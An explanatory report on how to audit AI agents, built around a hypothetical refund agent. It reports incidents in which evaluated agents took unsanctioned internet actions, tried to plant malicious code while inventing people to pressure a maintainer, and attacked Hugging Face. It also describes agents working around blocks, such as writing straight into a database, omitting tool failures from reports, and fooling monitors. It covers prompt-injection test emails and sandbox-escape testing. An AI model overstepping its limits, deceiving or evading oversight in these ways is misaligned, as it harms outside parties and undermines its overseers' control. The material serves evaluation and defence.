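The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access during a cyber challenge. According to its *Incident Report*, it wanted them to download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases.

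Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the two models because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online.

No agent escaped AISI's sandbox. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

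### Checks before and during the tests

Irregular and Anthropic both believed the network was closed, but a simple test from inside the sandbox could have shown them it was open. Before the agent enters the sandbox, the auditor should run a script inside it that tries to reach outside addresses by every available route, including through permitted services. Every attempt should fail. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the sandbox changes. Anthropic wants the configuration verified before every evaluation.

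An ordinary connection test would not have been enough for OpenAI, because it doesn't reveal unknown flaws. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, without internet access and under close supervision. Ideally this happens inside a second sandbox, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. OpenAI now places two separate layers of network controls around high-risk tests, so that one flaw should not be enough for a model to escape.

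These measures take time, but Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation. The refund agent needs less of this work because its four tools do not run code and its safeguards stay on as part of the frozen version. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall below 1% of the original rate when they ran with the harness and system prompt of a released product. OpenAI tested only its own models on one evaluation, so an auditor should still test the isolation. Agents that browse the web and execute code, which AIUC-1 also covers, need stronger containment.

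An auditor should never rely on telling the agent that it is offline. Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" over a claim such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, but the claim would then be false and give the agent a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Instructions can help, but they are not enough to keep an agent in the sandbox. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The auditor can't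 add an instruction to the refund agent without changing the frozen system prompt, so the network controls have to contain it.

The auditor needs to check the test's invented names before every run, because someone could register a matching domain after the test is designed. Irregular now recommends checking continuously. Reserved endings such as ".test" avoid this problem for email addresses and websites, but the auditor should also check the names of invented companies and software packages.

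The auditor should confirm that each task has a solution within the permitted scope. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, but those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI notes that this only partly explains the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. For the refund agent, an impossible task might be a request about an order missing from the database. The auditor can include such a case deliberately, as long as the agent can escalate it to staff.

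During the tests, the auditor should monitor outbound traffic live, as well as the agent's written reasoning. When Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A network log shows that a connection left the sandbox, whatever the agent believed. Live monitoring is difficult in hacking tests, where, as Irregular points out, permitted actions also look like attacks. It is much easier with the refund agent, which has no reason to contact anything except the model.

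Finally, the parties need to agree in advance who will tell outsiders if something gets out of the sandbox. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on July 27, four days after it started its review, and was still trying to reach one of them on July 30. AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to notify users whom an agent had contacted. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered the activity. OpenAI says it heard from AISI on August 3, six days after the discovery. In the refund audit, the auditor controls the sandbox and sees the logs first, so the contract could require it to notify the vendor and any affected outsider at the same time, within 24 hours.

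### The run record and the right to be told

Auditors sometimes discover a faulty configuration months after the tests. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that evaluators should keep a dated record of every run so that they can tell which runs used that configuration. The table shows such a record for one refund case, with invented values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Case 417; September 14, 2026, 10:32 to 10:41 |
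| Agent | Build 4.2.0, as described in the attached manifest |
| Sandbox | Version 12, hash 5d20… |
| Network access | Model interface only; isolation test passed at 10:30 |
| Permitted systems | Invented order database, mail server and payment ledger; names checked September 14 |
| Safeguards | Refund limit check and email filter both on |
| Shared equipment | Virtual machine used for this vendor only; relay shared with two other customers |
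| Evidence | Trace and network log, archive number 88-417 |

The record of each run's network access has to come from a test. If Irregular had recorded the intended setting instead, every affected run would have appeared as offline, and the records would have been useless for finding the incidents.

Suppose that in January 2027 the auditor learns that the shared relay let some outside traffic through from September 12 to 15. It searches the records and finds that 140 of the 1,300 refund cases used the relay on those dates. It can then examine the network logs for those cases, tell the vendor which ones are in doubt and repeat them if necessary. Without the records, it would have to search every trace for signs of internet access. Anthropic's first review shows how such a search can miss runs.

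SC Media's commentary also proposes two contract terms. The first requires the evaluator to notify a customer of any serious fault in an environment that the customer's tests used, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. Ordinary contracts often require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own project. The second entitles the customer to have its past runs checked against the faulty configuration and to receive the result. The evaluator would not have to reveal other customers' confidential information.

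These are one commentator's proposals, and they would add to the evaluator's storage and legal costs. The commentary keeps the duty to notify manageable by limiting it to serious faults in equipment that the customer's runs used. In the refund case, the vendor is the auditor's customer, so the retailer would not be notified unless its own contract required the vendor to pass the notice on. Both contracts should also set how long the auditor keeps the logs, which should be at least as long as the retailer relies on the audit.

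## What access the auditor needs

The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box leave out much of what the refund agent's auditor needs, such as the payment ledger, the system prompt and enough time to run 1,300 cases. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* separates access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for the work. It also classes the model's raw written reasoning and versions that don't refuse requests as black-box access, so a buyer couldn't tell from the label alone whether the auditor had either.

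Access needs to be divided even more finely for agents, because an auditor might be able to use every tool but see none of the agent's reasoning, or might read the whole prompt but have only two days for testing.

### The kinds of access

The auditor first needs to use the agent with the tools it will have in deployment, and to see what those tools did. For the refund agent, this means its four tools, a test account with the right permissions, and the payment ledger. If the vendor offers only a demonstration page where the agent replies in text, the auditor can see what the agent promises customers but not the refunds it issues. The auditor should also be able to call the tools without the agent, to check whether the software enforces the refund limit or relies on the model to follow its instructions.

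The auditor needs to read the system prompt and the tool descriptions, because the manifest identifies them only by their hashes. Suppose the agent rejects every email that claims "a manager approved this". The system prompt may warn against that exact phrase, and if it does, the auditor should try other wordings. Evaluators of frontier models also need to see the system prompt. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, the prompt can help them work out whether the model lacks the knowledge or is following an instruction to refuse.

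Traces show the order of events, so an auditor can distinguish between two cases that both end without a refund, one because the agent read the policy and the other because the order lookup crashed. The model's written reasoning may also suggest why the agent acted as it did, although it isn't always an accurate account. OpenAI has shared reasoning traces with METR and Apollo Research since GPT-5, for assessments of deception and deliberate underperformance. The refund agent's vendor can pass on only the reasoning that the developer's interface returns.

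To test some claims, the auditor needs a version of the agent with the safeguards off. If none of the 300 dishonest customers gets an improper refund, the model may have resisted them, or the email filter may have stopped their messages first. The auditor can repeat the attacks without the filter. If 40 of the 300 then succeed, the retailer knows that an attacker who gets past the filter could be paid. This version is a different configuration, so it needs its own manifest, and the auditor must report its results separately. For frontier models, the equivalent is often a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

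Access to the model's internals can include log-probabilities, which express how likely the model was to choose each word. An evaluator can use them to estimate the chance of an answer without sampling the model hundreds of times. Activations may reveal information that the answer leaves out. Gradients, which measure how small changes would affect the output, help an evaluator search for successful attacks. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model's refusals hide. The refund agent's vendor rents its model, so it can offer little of this access.

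Documents and interviews give auditors information that tests can't. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to see governance records, training processes and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. Developers can also share their internal test results in varying detail. The least detailed option is a yes-or-no attestation, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. An attestation is easy for the developer to give, but the evaluator cannot check it. A description of the methods is more useful, and full reports with transcripts let the evaluator look for mistakes.

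The records an auditor needs sometimes don't exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes incomplete documentation and poor logging as common obstacles, partly because developers in a fast-moving industry treat documentation as optional. The refund auditor should ask for sample records before signing the contract.

Finally, the auditor needs time, queries and computing power. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. A longer period has drawbacks, since the developer must supervise the work and may change the model before the audit ends.

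Query limits can have the same effect as a short deadline. If the vendor's test server handles 100 refund cases a day, the 1,300 cases take 13 days. An auditor with one week would have to drop almost half of them, and the scope statement would no longer accurately describe the audit.

### Matching access to the claim

It is better for an auditor to start from the claims the audit is meant to support and request the access they require. An auditor who asks for everything will probably spend weeks negotiating, and much of what it receives may be irrelevant. The table gives the minimum access needed to support each claim.

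| Claim | Least access that can support it |
|---|---|
| The refund tool rejects any single request above $200 | The refund tool, which the auditor calls directly from a test account |
| The agent never pays more than $200 in total on one order in 300 attempts | The frozen agent with all four tools, and the payment ledger |
| The agent looks up the order before it pays | Traces of tool calls and their results |
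| The agent resists dishonest emails even when the filter misses them | A version with the filter off, and the payment ledger |
| Staff review escalated refunds before any money moves | Case records and interviews with the staff |
| The vendor's published error rate is correct | The vendor's test cases, scoring rules and transcripts, and enough queries to rerun a sample |
| The underlying model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack | A version without refusals, a strong harness, a large token budget and several weeks |
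| The underlying model has no hidden objective | Weights and training data, which may still not be enough |

The first two rows look similar, but the second requires access to the whole agent because a limit on single requests doesn't prevent repeated payments on one order.

The contract should give the auditor the traces of failed cases and a random sample of successful ones. The vendor could fairly object if the auditor demanded the model's reasoning for the $200 claim, since the ledger shows whether the agent paid it correctly. But if the agent overpays, the vendor will want to know why, and the auditor can't explain the failure from the ledger alone. The auditor needs the successful traces to spot cases that passed by accident.

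The claim in the last row is about the developer's model, and the retailer can't expect the refund auditor to settle it. The auditor should leave such claims out of the audit's scope rather than test them with inadequate access.

### The argument over black-box access

In 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs cannot audit it rigorously. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the auditor thinks of. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

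Later research supports part of this argument. *Expanding External Access* cites experiments in which evaluators changed a model's activations or weights and found harmful capabilities that ordinary prompting had missed. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, so the second does not independently endorse the first, but other researchers ran some of the experiments it cites.

The clearest demonstration that extra access can decide whether an audit finds a serious problem is an auditing game, in which teams investigate a model with a known but undisclosed flaw. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) summarises a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in 2025. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while the team limited to API access did not. The result doesn't show whether the weights or the training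 data mattered more, because the successful team had both. Differences in skill between the teams could also have contributed.

Other comparisons have found smaller benefits. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which deception detectors that used a model's internals only slightly outperformed those that did not. The 2024 argument therefore holds for some audits, but others need access to internals less than it implies. Goyal and colleagues set out to measure the difference.

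### Measuring access, data and compute together

Goyal and colleagues simulated an auditor by training a probe, a small neural network, to carry out one audit task. They varied its access, data and compute. Access ($\ell$) started with the audited model's output, then added its raw scores or probabilities and its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), working backwards from the output. Data ($n$) was the number of queries or transcripts. Compute ($p$) was the number of parameters in the probe, so it measures the auditor's analytical capacity, not the audited model's compute budget.

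For each combination, they trained the probe with only those resources and tested it on cases it had not seen. They ran every combination 64 times with different random settings. The best score, $P(\ell,n,p)$, indicates how well an auditor with those resources could do. A level curve connects combinations with equal scores. Data can replace access wherever

$$P(\ell_{\text{low}},\, n_{\text{high}},\, p) = P(\ell_{\text{high}},\, n_{\text{low}},\, p)$$

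An auditor who cannot see the hidden layers could ask for more queries instead, if enough data would let them do as well as an auditor who can. If no amount of data closes that gap, extra queries cannot fully replace access to the hidden layers.

The researchers applied this method to three tasks.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the real response, or the response to another input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
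| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "approve" and "reject". AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated response) than to a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

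In the fairness task, access made little difference. The gap is the absolute difference between two averages:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for person $x$, and $a$ is that person's group. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. The outputs already contain the information the auditor wants, so the main difficulty is collecting and using enough of them.

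The manipulation task gave almost the opposite result. In this task, the simulated developer replaced the model's response to a query with its response to a similar input from the other category. A probe that saw only the final prediction scored about 0.50, however much data or compute it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These gains bring the average to roughly 0.7, so the probes still made many mistakes. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

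For this task, an auditor with the lowest level of access could not make up for it with more data. The developer had chosen a plausible answer, so a thousand plausible answers gave the probe no more information than one. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers of activations would be harder for a developer than changing an answer. A determined developer might still try, and the auditor would then need a sophisticated probe and many samples to check whether the layers were consistent.

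The lie-detection task came closer to the models inside agents. It used transcripts from Liars' Bench, which labels every reply honest or dishonest. In the training transcripts, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts partly made up for a lack of access to hidden layers. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.06 with them. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with one layer and only 100 transcripts. A probe with one layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. With 3,000 transcripts,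 making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The averages hide large differences between the models. The probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma when it used only the text of the replies. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma might therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

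The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to an average of 0.67 on new ones. In one new setting, models were pressured on a harmful topic and gave a different answer than they did under neutral conditions. With 3,000 transcripts, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 there, no better than guessing. More access or more data sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probe learned features peculiar to the lies it was trained on. An auditor who relies on high scores on familiar lies could therefore overestimate how much deeper access will help detect other kinds.

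Goyal and colleagues tested classifiers and language models, not tool-using agents. Their classifiers had five input features, and their language-model transcripts came from a benchmark. None of the systems handled orders, kept a memory between steps or moved money. The researchers trained their probes with correct answers, which an auditor often lacks. Their contour charts use the best of 64 runs on the test data, so they somewhat overstate what an auditor would achieve with one attempt. On the other hand, a different audit method might score higher with the same resources.

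The refund agent's rate of wrong payments is plausibly similar to the fairness gap, since both depend on outputs that an auditor can count. If so, asking for more cases would be better than asking for deeper access to the model. However, nobody has measured how traces, tool permissions or time trade off against more cases. Goyal and colleagues say that their method could be extended to logs, documents and the length of an audit.

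### Why developers resist, and what can be done

Developers object mainly that access could expose trade secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and access to activations and gradients makes reverse engineering easier. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry one firm's methods to another. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report from October 2026, mentions a similar worry that evaluators working inside AI companies could take proprietary information to rivals.

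The security objection is strongest for model versions without safeguards. A dishonest evaluator could use such a model to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak a list of prompts that defeat the safety filters. Limiting evaluators to an ordinary API doesn't eliminate the risk, because researchers have used such APIs to extract training data from models and break their safeguards.

Privacy is a concern when training data, logs or traces contain information about real people. The refund auditor can mostly avoid this because the sandbox contains invented customers. If the auditor wants to examine the agent's past work for another retailer, the vendor would have to remove names and addresses first or refuse the request.

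Developers also point out that giving auditors access takes staff time. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a release. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce this work.

On-site access answers many of the confidentiality concerns, because the evaluator works in the developer's offices, on the developer's equipment, and takes nothing away. The safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research worked this way at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, in a pilot of what they call embedded evaluation. According to The Straits Times, each sent one researcher, who saw OpenAI's internal code and documentation and could talk to some of its technical staff. OpenAI had people accompany the researchers, and the devices it issued never left the building. This arrangement protects the developer well, but it also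 lets the developer see what the evaluators look at.

Developers can also keep the model on their own servers and let evaluators run approved white-box analyses through an interface. Evaluators receive the results but never the weights. Temporary accounts, records of every access and permissions limited to the task reduce the security risk further. Evaluators can run only the analyses the interface supports, so developers' choices still limit what the audit can examine.

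A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that processes data without exposing it to the people who operate the machine. In principle, an auditor could use one to run a secret test on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. A developer could also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove a statement about its model or data without revealing either. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* acknowledges that such tools probably need to become more efficient at large scale and easier to operate before developers can rely on them.

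Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also propose using AI to summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. This would protect the documents, but the summaries could leave out something important.

Staged access limits exposure by giving auditors more access only when the risk or the findings justify it. *Expanding External Access* proposes three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a small update to an existing model. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a model significantly more capable than its predecessor. White-box access with comprehensive information would be for a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. The paper links these levels to the "appropriate" access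 that the Code of Practice calls for, but the Code doesn't define the term in detail, and the link is the researchers' own interpretation.

For the refund agent, the auditor could begin with the tools, the configuration and the ledger, and receive the reasoning traces if more than two ordinary requests went wrong. The parties need to agree on that trigger beforehand. Otherwise the vendor would decide whether to release more evidence just after learning that it might be embarrassing.

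These remedies make it hard to justify refusing all further access, but they don't show that every firm can safely provide white-box access now. *Expanding External Access* cites the fact that companies often volunteer for outside assessments as one reason the benefits might outweigh the difficulties. That is weak evidence, since a company that volunteers for a limited assessment may still have good reasons to refuse a deeper one.

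### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They published unusually full details of their access, although they were investigating an incident rather than auditing agents before release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the restrictions that Goyal and colleagues list and adds some context.

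Three researchers did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood Research on contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

The parties agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates to be covered, from June 26 to July 13. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the scope as only the week of the attack. That is narrower than those dates, although nearly all the transcripts the researchers read came from July 7 or later.

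Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The researchers also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months.

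The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from changing one detail of the situation to see whether the model behaved differently. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for most of the remaining 5%.

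METR's access was generous in other ways. OpenAI gave METR more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. METR also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits to analyse the material, and OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI also let METR use GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters that had at first interfered with the analysis. METR calls this "crucial for our work".

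With only two days, the investigators would have misunderstood a term in the agents' messages. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they thought the term, "PHASEONE", referred to a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. On that visit they also learned that "PHASEONE" was part of an agent's name, and that agent turned out to have organised much of the group's work.

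The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to request data and rely on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted (whether the agents could have altered the logs is a separate problem). They sampled 100 messages from the board, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is good evidence that the transcripts were complete within the agreed dates.

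OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They negotiated wording to mark the redactions, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers therefore learn more about the redactions than they did in the July and August pilot, where METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times.

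METR thanked OpenAI for its openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. The Indian Express emphasised that OpenAI had dictated the terms. Both descriptions have some basis in the report. The investigators had enough evidence to reconstruct what the agents did during the attack, but not the scope or access to judge why the model behaved that way or whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

The refund auditor's contract should include one of these terms, letting the auditor tell the retailer which access it requested and which requests the vendor refused, even if the vendor is allowed to redact the details. If the vendor refused to provide a version without the email filter, for example, the retailer would know that nobody had tested the model's own resistance to dishonest customers.

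## Running the tests and counting the failures

Before the first of the 1,300 runs, the auditor writes down the cases, the scoring rules and the conclusion each possible result would support. The AI Security Institute calls this preregistration, and leaves only the final prompts and settings open because its staff have to tune those on the model. In the refund audit, a written plan stops either party from redefining a failure after seeing a result it dislikes.

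### The test plan

The table divides the refund agent's cases into five kinds of test, with invented numbers.

| Kind of test | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | A customer returns a $60 jacket within the refund period | 800 |
| Edge cases | An order costs exactly $200; a customer returns one item out of three | 120 |
| Long cases with tool errors | The payment service makes a refund but never confirms it | 80 |
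| Hostile instructions in emails | A forged thread shows a manager approving $450 | 180 |
| Attempts to exceed permissions | A customer asks for $350 in two payments | 120 |

The first three rows cover the 1,000 cases with honest customers. Ordinary requests should follow the retailer's real mix of products, amounts and reasons for return, or the auditor will learn little about how the agent performs in a normal week. Edge cases and tool errors make up a fifth of the 1,000, far more than in real use, so the auditor reports results for each group separately, along with the total used for the pass threshold.

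The 180 hostile emails test prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text to redirect the agent that reads it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers safety tests of a model released that September, separates direct attacks from indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the operator's instructions, while in an indirect attack the hostile instructions are in someone else's content, such as a web page. A refund email can carry both, because the customer can insist on a forbidden payment or paste in a forged exchange between two managers.

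The permission tests examine what the agent does after a person or system refuses it. In the refund sandbox, the payment tool might reject a $350 refund, and the auditor would watch for an agent that then splits it into payments of $200 and $150. OpenAI ran a similar test that began just after a workplace system had blocked an action. At the highest reasoning effort, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the released product's safeguards.

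Tool errors need their own test cases. The mock payment tool fails to confirm one payment in fifty, so 1,000 honest cases with one payment each would produce only about 20 such faults, most of them in simple cases. In the 80 long cases, the auditor places the fault deliberately, for example after the fourth email about a disputed order. The auditor also checks whether the agent admits the problem. OpenAI gave its models a task that normally requires a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the final messages that didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra.

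Scripted cases cover only the tricks the auditor thought of beforehand, so human testers should also attack the agent freely. The AI Security Institute uses two methods. In scenario-based probing, experts work through defined steps, such as those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start from a broad aim like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. For the refund agent, the aim could be to get back more than the customer paid. The Institute usually tests each scenario only once, so this kind of work can reveal a failure but cannot measure how often it happens. If a tester finds a trick that works, the auditor turns it into a scripted case and repeats it.

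The emails testers used to develop an attack should not count toward its success rate. If they revised one email until the agent paid, that email's success doesn't show how well the attack works in other cases. For the same reason, the Institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

### Scoring the runs

The simplest way to score a run is to check the final state of the sandbox against the rules. The payment ledger shows whether the agent paid more than $200 on an order, and a short program can check all 1,300 ledgers in seconds.

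An agent can reach the right final state by breaking a rule. OpenAI's card describes a case in which a user asked GPT-6 Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. The application denied Astra access, so the agent opened an administrative connection and wrote the memberships directly into the database without asking. A program that checked only whether the fake users existed would have passed the run.

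The refund agent could do something similar with staff approval. Suppose it pays $260 on an order at 10:04 and a staff member approves the payment at 10:06. The final records contain both the payment and the approval, but only the trace shows that the agent paid first. The auditor can write a program to check the order of these events too. A program can also score success in the AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag exercises, but each exercise also has a defined scope and rules. The institute therefore has people review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations.

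Identifying some failures takes judgement. The retailer's policy might exclude items that a customer has "clearly used", and no program can decide whether a shirt worn to one wedding qualifies. Human graders can, but one person would need about 108 hours to grade 1,300 traces at five minutes each. Language models grade much faster. At the AI Security Institute, experts write a rubric for the grading model, compare its scores with human experts' scores, and repeatedly revise the grading prompt.

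Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. If a grading model wrongly flags 1% of clean cases, it will report about ten false failures in 1,000 ordinary requests, while the refund agent may have only two real ones. A person should therefore confirm every flag. Missed failures are harder to find, particularly if the grader and the agent run on the same model and share its mistakes. The auditor can have people grade a random sample of the cases the grader passed.

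The auditor also has to decide what to count. The 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests with open internet access came from 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs included at least one. Dividing 19 by 122 would give almost 16%, which overstates the share of runs with an unsanctioned action because some runs contained several. The refund audit counts cases, so three wrongful payments on one order are one failure.

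### Choosing the harness and the budget

Evaluators of frontier models use a standard harness for comparisons and a tuned one for capability claims. OpenAI considers it ideal, but impractical at present, to build a harness for each combination of task and system. For comparisons, it suggests either one shared harness or a fixed set that the evaluator chooses before testing. It also asks those evaluating its own models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, since a stripped-down interface could make the models look weaker than they are for ordinary users.

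The choice of agent configuration affects the cost of an evaluation as well as the score. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a $22,000 comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 across configurations.

The refund agent's harness is frozen, so testers try to draw out the worst failure through the simulated customers instead. A standard set of 300 fixed emails lets the retailer compare two vendors fairly. A stronger test uses a language model as the dishonest customer, which reads each reply and changes its approach. OpenAI used both kinds of attacker against Astra. Half of the prompts in its fixed sets came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training, so that Astra could not pass just by learning that attacker's habits. Testing the claim about the $200 limit requires the adaptive customer, because a real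 dishonest customer would also try again.

The token budget can matter as much as the harness. In the AI Security Institute's cyber-range tests (simulated attacks on whole networks), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced the gain of up to 59% that OpenAI cites. The Institute's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, argues that an agent's capability varies with the budget, so a single score measures it at only one budget.

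In that work, agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrower cyber tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

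Extra budget doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A dishonest customer can also check whether an attempt worked, by seeing whether the money arrives. A bigger budget for the simulated attacker would therefore probably reveal more failures. Giving the refund agent a bigger budget would test a different product, because its manifest allows at most 40 steps per case.

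Large token budgets are expensive. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes an evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens in total. It found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. However, new models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict, so runs with small budgets may rank two models correctly and still miss what the better one can do.

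An auditor can also save money by distributing the runs unevenly. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The refund auditor could use this method if the stopping rule is in the plan. Otherwise the vendor might press the auditor to stop while the count is still zero.

### A published rate of out-of-scope actions

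In recent pre-release tests for rule-breaking, the AI Security Institute examined whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software projects outside the cybersecurity challenges it was given. In these simulated challenges, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models generated the result of every tool call, so nothing reached a real system.

When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra accessed it in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, according to OpenAI's card. The Institute reduced this to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%, by rewriting the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly.

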